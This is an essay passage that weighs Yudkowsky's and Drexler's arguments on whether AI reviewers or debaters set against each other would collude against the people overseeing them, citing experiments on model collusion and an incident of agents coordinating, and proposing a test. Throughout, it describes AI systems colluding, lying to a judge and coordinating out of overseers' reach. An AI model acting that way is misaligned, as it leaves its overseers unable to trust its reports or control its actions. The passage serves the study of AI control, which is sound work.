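Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they can reason about one another's code. He argues that sufficiently intelligent systems could then probably behave as a single agent, and that humans could not take part in their agreements because humans cannot reason reliably about such code.

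The strength of Drexler's argument depends on how independent the systems are. If each of 50 reviewers would join a conspiracy with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, the probability that all of them join is only about 0.5%. But if there is a 30% chance that something in their common training makes them all willing to join, that probability rises to about 30%, and adding more reviewers hardly lowers it.

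The evidence on independence is mixed. Models from different companies share many mistakes, and mixing them did not reliably reduce collusion in Lee's markets. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals in Zeng and Rudzicz's games left other models without the partner they sought, which is the kind of obstacle Drexler has in mind. Those refusals depended, however, on how the experimenters worded the offer. The Hugging Face incident shows that an attempt to keep agents apart can fail by accident.

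Yudkowsky's argument requires agents to predict one another well enough to rely on a bargain. Program equilibrium shows how they could do this by reading each other's programs, but nobody can yet read a language model's decisions that way. A more capable model might not be able to either, since its partner would also be more complex. The experiments so far do not show such skill, and some of the pairs that Nakamura and colleagues studied bungled their own plans to collude. However, the systems tested are much less capable than those Yudkowsky describes. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also acted together without any way to enforce a promise, so large-scale coordination may not require the abilities he describes.

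The two arguments also make different assumptions about what the agents want. In a strictly zero-sum debate, even perfectly coordinated agents gain nothing by lying, however intelligent they are. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires agents that want something outside the debate that the principal would not give them. Drexler expects people to build many systems for limited tasks, and these need not have such aims. If he is right, the principal mostly has to keep outside stakes small. If capable systems usually develop lasting aims of their own, they could gain by colluding in almost every debate, and the principal would depend on their failing to agree.

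Researchers could test part of this disagreement by giving debaters from several developers the same incentive to make the judge err, varying how much each debater could learn about the others, and counting how often one of them still exposed a lie.
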